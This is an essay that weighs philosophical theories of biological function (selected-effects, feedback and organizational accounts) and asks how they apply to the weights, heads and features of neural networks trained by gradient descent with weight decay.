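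An interpretability researcher who studies only a finished model is in Harvey's position, and may be right about a function without knowing its history. But Millikan trusts the signs because nothing as complex as an animal has ever come about without the right kind of history. (She accepts that if an exact double of a person formed by accident, its heart would have no function.) Nobody has established that the signs are as reliable inside a neural network, where a useful effect might be left over from the random starting weights. Researchers could check whether it was if they had a record of training.

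### Histories that nobody can recover

Amundson and Lauder, a philosopher and a biologist, make a more practical objection. They think it is virtually impossible to find out how selection acted on a particular structure in the past. Anatomists therefore use "function" for something they can measure in the laboratory. They may even test how a muscle behaves at 40% of its resting length when they know that it never contracts by more than 10% in life. To identify a selected effect from such measurements, a biologist must find out how the animal uses the structure in its environment, and then establish that the structure exists because of selection for that use and not by chance.

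This is a serious point about evidence, but it doesn't refute the theory, because a claim about the past can be true even if the evidence for it has been lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the further reply that some branches of biology can use Cummins's notion while others use the historical one. Amundson and Lauder would accept that much, since they set out to defend Cummins's notion, not to abolish the historical one.

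Most of the objection disappears for a network whose training was fully recorded. Engineers could keep the starting weights, the order of the training texts and the weights after every step. They could also rerun the training with one thing changed, whereas paleontologists cannot rerun the evolution of dinosaurs. But the record would consist of numbers, and engineers would have to infer from them which properties were selected for. Someone who had every checkpoint of GPT-2 Small but studied head 10.7 only on sentences about Mary and John would still have misdescribed it.

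### The finches

In 2022 Joshua Christie and colleagues argued that the theory depends on too simple a picture of evolution. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, describes their main example, the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. About a quarter of the birds are red-headed, and these have more testosterone and fight for nesting holes, while black-headed finches avoid fights and raise larger broods.

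Biologists model such cases with the Hawk–Dove game. Two birds meet over a resource worth V. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight, which costs the loser C. If a share p of the birds are Hawks, the average payoffs are

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

These are equal when p = V/C. With V = 2 and C = 8, a quarter of the birds are Hawks and both types average 0.75. Hawks do worse than Doves when they are more common than that and better when they are rarer.

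On the selected-effects theory, the function of the high testosterone is to defeat rivals for nesting holes. Christie and colleagues don't dispute this, but they object that the function doesn't explain why the trait is as common as it is, since the explanation must also include the harm the trait does when too many birds have it. The function would have been the same if the red-headed birds had driven out the black-headed ones, although the evolutionary history would have been different.

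Okasha replies that a function was only ever part of the explanation. Even in the simplest case, a full account of why a trait exists would mention the ancestral population, the genes involved and the available alternatives. The theory requires that someone with the complete history could identify the function, as they could for the finches, but not that they could infer the history from the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes a similar reply from Garson, who thinks that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what the theory is meant to explain. The old puzzle was how an effect could help explain a trait at all, and solving it often requires citing a partial contribution. Kingsbury (2023) also concludes that critics have mischaracterized the theory's aims and assumptions.

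Okasha seems right about this, but he acknowledges that his defense works only when evolution settles into a stable balance in which each animal's trait is the best response to the others' traits. Some populations never reach such a balance, so his defense does not cover them.

This objection would apply even if the record were complete, because it concerns the process rather than the evidence. A head's contribution depends on the other heads. Head 10.7 suppresses copying, which lowers the loss only if something else in the model copies too much, so the head's value could change, or even reverse, as the other heads changed. Engineers often stop training while the loss is still falling, and parts that were still changing in response to one another at that point may not have the stability that Okasha requires.

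He also raises a case that Christie and colleagues do not. Suppose a bird inherits only a *probability* of fighting. Fighting has effects, such as winning a nest, but it is hard to name an effect of fighting with probability 0.25. The thing that evolves is therefore not the thing with the recognizable effect. Networks have a version of this problem, since gradient descent adjusts individual weights, while a whole head or circuit does the copying.

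### Causes or effects

García-Valdecasas and Deacon think the selected-effects theory locates function in the wrong place. Two of their four objections are that the theory cannot distinguish functions from incidental effects, or working parts from neutral and harmful ones. They cite the redness of heart muscle, and wisdom teeth, which come through misaligned or stuck in about a quarter of people. But as they acknowledge, these objections apply only to versions of the theory that count everything animals pass on. Sober's distinction deals with the redness, and counting only recent selection helps with the teeth.

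Their other two objections are aimed at every version. They argue that natural selection does no physical work. It only filters traits, and organisms have to live and breed before there is anything to filter. The benefit to the organism therefore comes first, and selection only preserves the traits that provide it. They also see a regress. If today's hearts have a function because selection favored earlier hearts, those earlier hearts must already have been working, and the same is true of the hearts before them.

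The regress is a smaller problem than it seems, because the first hearts only needed to have the *effect* of moving blood, which did not already have to be their function. Hearts in later generations had that function because earlier hearts had moved blood. The theory implies that a beneficial trait has no function when it first appears, and its defenders accept this.

The argument about work is a disagreement over what a function is. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would identify a function with the work an organism continually does to keep itself from decaying, which is close to the organizational accounts of function. Millikan could answer that this describes how a heart functions now, but not what a stopped heart is for.

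The comparison with a sieve fits networks badly, because a sieve acts on things that something else has made, whereas gradient descent makes the changes itself. A full record of training would include the size of every change and the gradient that produced it. It would therefore contain the causes that García-Valdecasas and Deacon find missing from histories of selection, though these would be causes in the training procedure, not work the network does to keep itself going.

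## Function as feedback

Some philosophers base function on feedback instead of selection, but they use the word "feedback" for two different things. One is the kind of loop in which a thermostat responds to the gap between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting, and acts to close it. This loop keeps the temperature steady but does nothing to preserve the thermostat. The other is a loop that preserves the part itself, as when the heart pumps blood that feeds its own muscle.

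### Correcting an error

The thermostat idea grew out of the Second World War. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. They then joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in writing a short essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, kept the word "teleological" for behavior under the control of negative feedback. Their idea comes to three conditions on a system and a target:

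1. The system's state can differ from the target.
2. The difference affects what the system does next.
3. What the system does next tends to shrink the difference.

When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends until it closes a switch. The heater then warms the room until the strip straightens and opens the switch. On this view, a part has a function if it contributes to this kind of correction, as the strip does by registering the temperature.

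A torpedo that seeks its target meets the conditions. A clock doesn't, because its hands are not moving toward any final position, and neither does a gun, even when someone fires it for a purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but not teleological when the strike is so fast that no signal from the frog could alter it once it has begun.

If the system removes a fraction k of its error at each step, then

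new error = (1 − k) × old error

If each correction is k times the current error, then with k = 0.5 an error of 4 falls to 2 and then to 1. With k = 2.5, it goes from 4 to −6 to 9, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light and misses it in this way. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They based this on what goes wrong when the cerebellum fails, without using its evolutionary history.

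### The ball, the missing goal and the dial

A ball in a bowl of syrup obeys the same equation, with k between 0 and 1. The farther the ball is from the bottom, the harder gravity pulls it back, so it meets all three conditions. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) repeat the philosopher Mark Bedau's complaint that cybernetic criteria cannot separate goal-directed systems from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. The ball is an especially awkward case for neural networks because people often picture gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill.

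Ernest Nagel, who developed the cybernetic idea into a general account of goal-directed systems, answered this objection by requiring that the quantities involved in the correction be able to vary independently of one another. When a person gets cold, the blood vessels in the skin narrow and the muscles shiver, and either could in principle happen without the cold. The force on the ball can't vary independently of the ball's position, because the position fixes it. This requirement separates goal-directed systems from the ball, but less sharply than it seems to. In a working thermostat, the temperature also fixes whether the switch is open. We can make the two independent only by imagining that someone forces the switch, but someone could also change the force on the ball by tilting the bowl.

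Searches for things that don't exist raise a different problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a system needs signals from its goal at some time in order to reach it. But people have searched for the philosopher's stone, which doesn't exist and so can't send signals. Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. The natural reply is to put the target inside the system. A heater that is too weak to bring a room to 20 degrees still responds to the gap between the room's temperature and the one set on the dial. This works well for heaters, but in the search for the stone the internal target has to be something like a description of the stone, and an account of purpose that relies on descriptions comes closer again to relying on minds.

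The three conditions also don't cover who set the thermostat's dial. If a child turns it to 35, the thermostat will correct every deviation from 35, and the conditions don't distinguish this from working well. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all tend to settle into steady or repeating patterns, but that their standards have different origins. A designer or user assigns the thermostat's function. If finding a preferred state were enough to establish a function, an observer could not tell a standard the system generates for itself from one somebody imposed on it.

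Even where the three conditions clearly hold, they explain why the temperature is steady but not why there is a thermostat. Some biologists accepted this and turned to natural selection for the second explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, feedback mechanisms explain why organisms behave as if they had goals, and natural selection explains why organisms have those mechanisms. Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, defended a similar view and added that evolution is not itself a negative feedback system. On this view, a feedback account of function cannot replace a historical account of why a part exists.

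### Goals without a correcting loop

A more recent account keeps the goals but no longer requires the correcting loop. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed it in 2017, and Dong and Piccinini explain it for a wider audience in *Rethinking Biological Functions*. On this account, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Neurons produce heat and transmit signals, but only the signals contribute to these goals in the right way, so the heat is a by-product.

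The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents. Dong and Piccinini imagine someone who leaves the office to buy painkillers for a headache just before a bomb destroys the building. The headache saved a life, but headaches don't regularly do that. The word "type" allows for malfunction. A failing heart still has the function of pumping because hearts in general contribute to survival by pumping. It malfunctions when it does not pump at the rate the situation requires. Digestion that slows during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more.

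On this account, a useful trait has a function sooner than it does on the selected-effects theory. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, Dong and Piccinini think we can say what the mutation is for before selection has acted on it. They also extend the account to tools, so an induction head might have a function much as a can opener does, by regularly contributing to the goals of the people who use the model.

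The account depends mostly on its list of goals, which is open to some doubt. Dong and Piccinini describe the goals as ones that populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. That is plausible for survival and reproduction, but it's hard to see why a population must help members of other species. The account also doesn't explain why a part is there, since a trait can contribute to survival every day even if that contribution had nothing to do with how the trait arose or was maintained.

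### Parts that help to preserve themselves

Organizational accounts take up exactly that point. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, sets out the heart's loop before attacking the theory built on it. The heart beats and so circulates blood. The blood carries nutrients to the body's cells and takes away their waste, and some of those cells are the heart's own. In its basic form, the theory gives a part T the function of doing F when:

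1. T does F.
2. Doing F helps to maintain an organized system that contains T.
3. T persists partly because that system does.

A bee's stinger doesn't preserve itself in this way, though it helps the bee's kind to multiply. Garson therefore thinks the theory should accept either self-preservation or multiplication, as Gerhard Schlosser's 1998 version did. Versions also differ on whether past or future contributions count. Schlosser considers how a part contributes to its own future, while Peter McLaughlin considers how it has already contributed. Mossio and colleagues want an account that covers both.

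Bedau gave an example that makes the basic conditions look too easy to meet. A stick floating down a stream lodges against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick stays there partly because of what it does, but we would hardly call pinning itself to the rock its function.

To solve this problem, Schlosser requires complexity, meaning that the system can bring about its own recurrence in different ways in different circumstances. Garson's example is the mimic octopus, which can imitate a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake. The stick, the leaking hose, and the neuron whose constant output of zero shields its weights from training fail the requirement because each has only one way of persisting. Garson supposes Schlosser would say that a moth's camouflage meets it, even though camouflage does just one simple thing, because it keeps alive a moth that can do many things.

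Mossio and colleagues instead start from the candle flame. A flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes wax and draws in oxygen, so that the burning continues and the flame with it. They call this circular dependence closure. But they deny that the parts of a flame have functions, because all its ingredients combine to produce a single pattern. In a living cell the contributions can be told apart: the membrane keeps the right chemicals concentrated inside, and DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. On their account, a trait T of a system S has a function when:

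1. T contributes to maintaining the organization of S.
2. The organization of S helps to produce and maintain T.
3. S is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

They illustrate the third condition with a chemical that does nothing except catalyze the production of more of itself. No part of that system has a function. If some of the molecules begin to make a membrane that keeps raw materials close by, the catalyst and the membrane do different jobs, and each has a function.

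The stick fails the third condition and probably the second, because the stream did not make it. Oxygen also fails the second. It helps maintain an animal that did not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional. They also answer the question about the dial, because the target of a self-maintaining system is the range of states in which it can continue to exist, and nobody has to choose that range.

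Mossio and colleagues do, however, allow a "secondary" function when a part's effect helps to sustain a more complex way of life than the most basic one that maintains the part. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but it may have the secondary function of holding up glasses, and the heart's noise may have a secondary function in a society with doctors. Philosophers use both as examples of effects that are not functions. Grading functions this way preserves some of the contrast between functions and lucky accidents, but it does not draw a firm line between them.

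### Dying cells and donkeys

In apoptosis, a cell breaks itself down in an orderly way, as the cells between an embryo's fingers do. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that the account of Mossio and colleagues cannot give a function to the traits responsible. The body gains from the cell's death, but the machinery that kills the cell does not preserve itself by doing so. A defender could reply that the surviving body will build the same machinery in other cells. That seems right, but it changes the claim, because the effect then preserves a different part from the one that produced it. On Holt's view, a trait can have a function either by maintaining the system it belongs to or by serving other systems of the same type.

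Traits that benefit offspring raise the same difficulty. A donkey's semen does little to keep the donkey alive. Greylag geese have a call that stops their young from trying to fly too early, but the call doesn't benefit the parent. In 2011 Mossio and colleagues proposed that parent and offspring together form a larger self-maintaining system, and that semen has its function within this system.

Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, reply that this larger system is just a lineage. A donkey's semen then has its function because earlier semen helped earlier donkeys to reproduce, as historical theories already said. They also argue that hearts have maintained the donkey lineage too, so there is no principled reason to treat hearts differently. If the function must belong to the particular thing that preserves itself, all the semen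 in a lineage would have to count as one scattered object, which they find outlandish.

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, answer that their critics have misunderstood closure. At one moment the heart maintains the lungs, and at the next the lungs maintain the heart. This chain of events becomes a circle only if we ignore their order and treat the heart at the first moment and the heart at the third as the same heart. Functions belong to this timeless pattern of dependence, in which a parent's semen and its offspring's semen can occupy the same place. Observing the pattern takes time, but a part doesn't need to have performed its function before in order to have it, and could perform it only once in the whole history of life.

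Mossio and Saborido never denied that their account explains why parts exist. The dispute is over whether that explanation must look backward, and here Artiga and Martínez seem to have the better case. A timeless diagram can show that hearts and lungs depend on each other, but explaining why a particular heart is still beating today requires citing something earlier, such as its having pumped blood a minute ago. Mossio and Saborido can still hold that the relevant past may be very short and need not include any selection. That would distinguish their account from the selected-effects theory, and the difference is important for a component that has no ancestors. Garson has claimed that every supposedly ahistorical theory of function covertly relies on history. Conley (2025) replies in *Functions and History* that Garson misreads the theories he attacks.

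### Who gains from the loop

In *Feedback Mechanisms and Their Beneficiaries* (McLaughlin, 2000), a chapter of his book on function, McLaughlin adds a different requirement to the basic loop. He argues that a part can have a function only if some system has a good and so can benefit from the part's effect. The leak in the laboratory hose helps preserve itself, but it doesn't benefit the hose, because nothing is good or bad for a hose. Bedau had used the same idea against the selected-effects theory. Clay crystals can replicate, pass on their structure and spread at different rates, which looks like natural selection, yet nobody thinks their parts have functions.

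McLaughlin knew that many supporters of historical accounts distrust talk of benefit because they see no process other than natural selection that would connect a part's benefits with its presence. A self-maintaining organism is meant to supply that connection, since the heart also keeps itself going by benefiting the animal.

It is hard to say what a good is. Garson complains that McLaughlin gives no real analysis of it, and doubts that anyone could without bringing values into a supposedly scientific account. Holt thinks the value is already there, in the assumption that persistence is the only good of a biological system, and that the account still fails to confine purposes to living things. The second objection is serious. If persisting is enough to have a good, flames and hurricanes have one, and the requirement excludes much less than McLaughlin needs. If something more is necessary,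 he has to say what it is. A low loss is clearly good for the people who want a language model to work, but it is much less clear that it is good for the model.

### Panic

Garson argues that Schlosser's account and that of Mossio and colleagues still ascribe functions to too many things, despite their extra conditions. His main example is panic disorder. Someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture, takes it for the start of a heart attack, and has a panic attack. Afterwards the person watches anxiously for odd sensations, so notices more of them. The person also avoids the posture, so never learns that it was harmless. Both habits make further attacks likely.

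Panic disorder keeps itself going by more than one route, as Schlosser requires. Its parts contribute in different ways, as Mossio and colleagues require: vigilance supplies sensations to misread, false beliefs lead to avoidance, and the attacks strengthen both. But psychologists and doctors describe the disorder as a dysfunction and do not say that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant. Organizational theorists could count only contributions to the whole organism as functions. Garson replies that this would defeat the purpose of a general theory of systems, and that some of these theorists have suggested that parts of ecosystems can have functions.

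Garson agrees that harmful things can have parts with functions, so the harm panic does to a person doesn't show that its parts lack them. He thinks resistance has a function for a tumor, because cancer cells vary and those that resist the immune system or a drug leave more descendants. He finds nothing comparable in panic disorder, which merely perpetuates itself. His objection therefore depends more on the absence of selection than on the harm, and someone who doubts that functions need selection may say that vigilance has a function within the panic cycle. But this notion of function departs from how clinicians talk, and organizational theorists can't easily dismiss clinicians' judgments about function, since they rely on similar judgments about flames and hoses.

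Mossio and colleagues could also deny that the panic cycle maintains itself in their sense, since the person's body supplies the energy and keeps the neurons alive, while the cycle only keeps certain habits in place. Reading their conditions this strictly would exclude the panic cycle, but it would also deny functions to every component of a neural network, because the network does nothing to keep its own hardware running or its weights in storage. A looser reading, which requires only that a part's effects help to keep the part as it is, might cover an induction head, but it would also cover the panic cycle.

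## Gradient descent as feedback on each part

For a single weight in a neural network, the loop that might keep a part in place is one line of arithmetic. With plain gradient descent and weight decay, each training step changes a weight w by

change in w = −η × (g + λw)

where η is again the learning rate, g is the slope of the loss in that weight, and λ is the decay rate. Call −g the pull of the loss.

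Gradient descent puts each weight in a feedback loop. The weight's value affects the network's outputs, which determine the loss. Backpropagation computes how the loss depends on the weight, and the update changes the weight accordingly. The next step repeats the calculation with the new value.

### Wright's formula, clause by clause

For Z to be the function of X, Wright's formula requires that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a consequence of X's being there. Here X is a weight and Z is the effect of lowering the loss. Engineers create every weight before training and training deletes none of them, so a weight's "being there" has to mean that its value is away from zero.

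We can check the second clause by setting the weight to zero. If the loss rises, then lowering the loss was a consequence of the weight's value. To check the first clause, we can continue training without the pull. If the weight then shrinks away, the pull was maintaining it, and the pull existed only because the weight affected the loss.

The phrase "because it does Z" fits less well at the start of training, because it describes why a weight stays better than why it first grows. A weight of zero does nothing, yet its slope may be steep, because backpropagation computes what a small increase *would* do. The weight therefore starts to grow because of an effect it would have, and its actual effect only later explains why it stays. This doesn't depend on the future, since the slope is computed from the present weights and text.

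The formula also gives every weight the same Z, namely lowering the loss. To say that a head is for copying in particular, we would have to know which kinds of text produce the gradient on its weights.

### A weight in balance

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a network has one weight and its loss is ½a(w − 1)². The best value is 1, and a measures how much the problem matters. The slope is a(w − 1). Let a = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.1. Starting from zero, the weight moves to 0.1, then to 0.189, and then more and more slowly until the two terms cancel:

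a(w − 1) + λw = 0, so w = a/(a + λ) = 1/1.1 = 0.909

At this point the pull is 1 − 0.9091 = 0.0909 and decay is 0.1 × 0.9091 = 0.0909. The weight stays still only because the two cancel at every step.

Suppose the problem disappears, perhaps because the engineers switch to texts in which it never comes up. Then a = 0, the pull is gone, and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The weight falls from 0.909 to about 0.33 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 500. Without decay, it would have settled at exactly 1 and stayed there indefinitely after the problem disappeared, as a vestige like the cyst of the blind cave fish.

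While the problem lasts, the weight's distance from 0.909 shrinks by 11% a step. The ball in syrup settles in the same way, so this is not evidence that the weight has a function. The weight also disappears when it stops affecting the loss, which is better evidence.

Weight decay matters for theories of function that count only recent history. With decay, if a weight is still large after a long time, recent gradient updates have usually helped keep it large, so its size is some evidence that training is maintaining it. Without decay, its size may come from updates made long ago or just from its random starting value.

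We can also calculate how far back "recent" reaches. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that the weights produced by AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent with weight decay, are a moving average of past updates. An update made s steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−s/τ), where τ = 1/(ηλ), η is the learning rate and λ is the decay rate. In the example, τ is 100 steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical decay rate for language models, and with a learning rate of 0.0004 that makes τ 25,000 steps. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which lengthens τ, so a part that loses its use late in training may hardly shrink.

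A part can also shrink while it is still useful. If the problem comes up in only one text in ten, the average value of a is 0.1 and the weight settles at 0.5. If it comes up in one text in a hundred, the weight settles at 0.091. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay had this kind of effect in language models, disproportionately harming performance on rare tokens even when the average loss barely changed. So if a part disappears, that is weak evidence that it was useless.

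Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, measured the two forces in a language model with 70 million weights by their effects on the sum of the squared weights. The pull can raise this sum, decay lowers it, and the random part of the updates raises it slightly. At step 250, the pull made up 93% of the total force and decay 2%. By the end of the run, at step 20,000, the pull made up 50% and decay 49%, close to the balance in the example.

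These are totals for the whole network, and individual weights may be far from balance. The run was also short relative to τ, which was at least 100,000 steps with Ding's settings. A weight that stopped being useful halfway through would have kept over 90% of its size, so in that model a weight's survival to the end of training is almost no evidence of recent use.

### Weights with no pull

Some weights in real networks have a slope of exactly zero throughout training. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and reads that row when the token appears in the text. If a token never appears, its row never affects the loss. Land and Bartolo (2024) pointed out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that such rows should tend to zero if weight decay applies to them and otherwise stay at their starting values.

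Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested this on OLMoE, a model whose training text is public. They found 251 rows that were almost zero. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, while every token that did occur had a row of ordinary size. Compounded over every step of the run, decay would shrink an unused row by a factor of about e^26 or e^27. All but one of the 251 rows had a length between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, which agrees well with this prediction.

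Some models use a single table both to read tokens and to score them as predictions. The model scores every token at every step, so even the row for a token that never appears has a slope, because training pushes that token's score down. Of 101 such models that Liu and colleagues surveyed, none had near-zero rows for tokens that ordinary text could produce, compared with 67 of 190 models with separate tables. In the shared tables, an unused token's row keeps its size because it helps stop the model from predicting that token. The model could also use the row to read the token, but that use played no part in keeping the row there.

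The same paper describes something much like Boorse's leaking hose. In certain newer designs, further training on text that contains one of the near-zero tokens can make the slopes for its row grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude. A routine safeguard divides all the slopes by their overall size, but that size is now too large for the computer's number format and comes out as infinity, so every slope becomes zero. The network learns nothing from that batch of text, and the row stays near zero, so the same failure can recur. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model on Telugu, this cancelled about 20% of the updates.

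Like the neuron that always outputs zero, the row satisfies Wright's formula without doing anything to lower the loss. A feedback account of function for networks should therefore require the feedback loop to include a reduction in the loss, not just some effect of the weight.

### Slope and whole effect

The slope measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas theories of function concern a larger effect. When biologists say that hearts are there because they pump blood, they are referring to what pumping did for the animals, not what a slightly stronger heart would have added.

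A perfectly adjusted part has zero slope even though it is as useful as it can be. In the example without decay, the weight settles at 1, where its slope is zero, but removing it would raise the loss from 0 to 0.5. With decay, there is a small slope at the balance point. Multiplying that slope by the weight gives 0.083, while removing the weight would actually raise the loss by 0.496.

Slope-based measures of importance have the same problem. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) multiplies each head's output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The result approximates how the loss would change if the head's whole output were scaled up slightly, and for a well-adjusted head that change averages zero. The study takes the absolute value of the result for each batch of data so that positive and negative values don't cancel. At the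 optimum, the score then reflects how much the results vary between batches, which is a poor guide to how much worse the network would perform without the head.

The problem also affects the claim that feedback maintains the part. Without decay, a weight at rest at its optimum has no pull on it. Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, raises the biological version of this difficulty for traits that lack variation. A partial answer for the weight is that if anything moved it to 0.9, a pull of 0.1 would start to bring it back. The feedback is then like a thermostat in a room that is already at the right temperature. With decay, the feedback actually maintains the weight, because decay keeps moving it off its optimum and the loss keeps pulling it back.

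### Adding up the path

We can recover the whole effect by adding up the slopes along the way. In the example without decay, the slope rises steadily from −1 to 0 as the weight goes from 0 to 1, so its average is −½. Multiplying that average by the distance traveled gives −½, the entire change in the loss.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, turned this into a measurement called Loss Change Allocation. At each training step, every weight gets a score:

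score = slope of the loss × movement of the weight

A negative score means the weight's movement lowered the loss, or "helped", and a positive score means it raised the loss, or "hurt". The scores of all weights over all steps add up to the total change in the loss.

The sum is exact only for infinitely small steps. In the example, using the slope at the start of each step gives a fall of 0.526 instead of 0.5. In real networks, this method overstated the fall by between 75% and more than 4,000%. Lan and colleagues therefore computed the slope at the beginning, middle and end of each step and gave the middle one four times the weight of each of the others. This reduced the error in the total to below 0.3%.

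They applied the method to small networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. On average, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped at each step, and a typical weight helped in about half of the steps. In one network that classified photographs, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. A single step therefore gives almost no evidence about what a weight is for. The loss falls because of a small surplus of help over harm, which is visible only when the scores are summed.

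In the same network, the changes to the first and last layers surprisingly added up to an increase in loss over the whole of training, in all ten runs. When Lan and colleagues froze the last layer at its random starting values, the network reached a lower loss. The network cannot give an answer without its last layer, so the frozen layer clearly has a function of Cummins's kind. But a frozen layer receives no feedback. The other layers adapted to it, and its own effects do not explain why its weights have the values they do.

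A path sum credits each weight for the change in loss as that weight moves, which isn't the same as the effect of removing the weight. The credit also depends on the order in which the weights change. Suppose the loss is 1 − uv for two weights u and v, both starting at zero. If u grows to 1 first, for some unrelated reason, the loss does not change and u gets no credit. When v then grows to 1, it gets all of the credit, although removing either weight would now undo the whole gain. This is arguably the right result for a historical account of function, since u did not grow because of its effect on the loss, but it is the wrong result for an account of present contribution.

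A more serious limitation is that the score misses upkeep. At the balance point in the example, the weight doesn't move, so its score is zero at every step, even though the loss is constantly pulling it back from decay. To see the upkeep, we have to separate the pull, which lowers the loss by about 0.0008 per step, from decay, which raises it by the same amount. Lan and colleagues trained without weight decay, so they didn't face this problem.

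Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) make this split in *ExPLAIND*. Their method divides the change in a network's outputs among individual weights, training steps and training examples, with a separate term for decay. With enough points along each step, the sums reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. They then set all but the highest-scoring weights of an image classifier to zero. With 70% to 99% of the weights removed, accuracy was comparable to that of a standard method that retrains the network after each cut. This is good evidence that path sums carry information about whole effects, even though the two differ.

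### From weights to heads and features

A head is a set of weights, so in principle its path sum is the sum of its weights' path sums. In 2020, *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* applied Loss Change Allocation to translation models, adding up the scores over chosen periods of training. For larger language models, published path sums mostly cover whole layers. Eichin, Du and colleagues simulated one training step at each of 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, which has 1.7 billion weights. Until about step 60,000, most of the fall in the loss came from the layers of neurons between the attention layers. After that, the attention layers contributed relatively more.

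Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used the method to study upkeep. They took passages that models in the Pythia family had memorized word for word. Some occurred more than five times in the training text, and others five times or fewer. For each passage, they measured whether updates from the passage itself, from other texts and from decay would improve or worsen the model's memory of it.

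The often-repeated passages behaved like the weight in the example. Other texts and decay kept eroding the memory, and each repetition restored it. So updates from other texts, as well as decay, can work against a weight. But memories of the rare passages lasted without repair, even though the models used weight decay. From early in training, updates from other texts had almost no effect on these memories on average, and in the second half of training the effect of decay also fell to about zero. Under decay, survival is therefore some evidence of recent upkeep, but not proof. These results rest on simulated updates that leave out momentum, which could bias them.

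The paper also compares path sums with removal. The input rows for tokens had some of the largest sums, but zeroing the top-ranked weights there damaged the model's predictions on other texts as quickly as the memories. Among the remaining weights, zeroing as few as 0.002% erased the memorized passages in the billion-weight model, with little other harm. The method gave no scores for single heads, so the researchers removed heads one at a time. Without one head in the first layer, the billion-weight model could reproduce only 6 of the 64 passages. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

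Work on individual heads during training has used other measures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a measure that estimates how sensitive the loss is to disturbances of a head's weights, tracked through the training of a small two-layer model. Heads of the same type had similar sensitivity curves. On code, disturbing the induction heads raised the loss much more than disturbing heads in the same model that store common phrases. Because the disturbances are finite in size, this measure can detect a useful head even when the slope of the loss with respect to its weights is zero. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compares heads in a Pythia model with the leading term of a formula for the gradient. The heads in a middle layer began to differ from one another sooner than those in an early or a late layer.

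The feedback account is harder to apply to features, because a feature is a pattern of activity and has no update rule of its own. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce the pattern and the weights that use it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) matched features between checkpoints of a Pythia model and compared their causal effects. Many low-level features faded between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, while features that detect grammatical categories grew stronger. This comparison shows which features lasted, but not what caused them to last.

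*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) comes closer to a path sum for something other than a weight or a layer. It extends Loss Change Allocation to single examples and to arbitrary directions, each combining many weights. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, the ordinary loss curves separated the examples only by digit position. The curves for particular directions also showed when the model learned to carry a digit. A direction in the weights may be a better candidate for a part with a function than any single weight, though it is not a feature either.

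### Momentum, adaptive steps and noise

Most networks are trained with modified versions of the plain update rule. With momentum, each update uses a running average of recent slopes. Lan and colleagues calculated that at a common setting, 0.9, the information in an update is nine steps old on average. The weight still responds to its effect on the loss, but it responds late and can move the wrong way in the meantime. They suspected that this delay explained why the last layer hurt. When they shortened the delay for that layer alone, it began to help, almost in proportion to the reduction, while its neighbors helped less. A nine-step delay matters little to the question of function when decay acts over thousands of steps.

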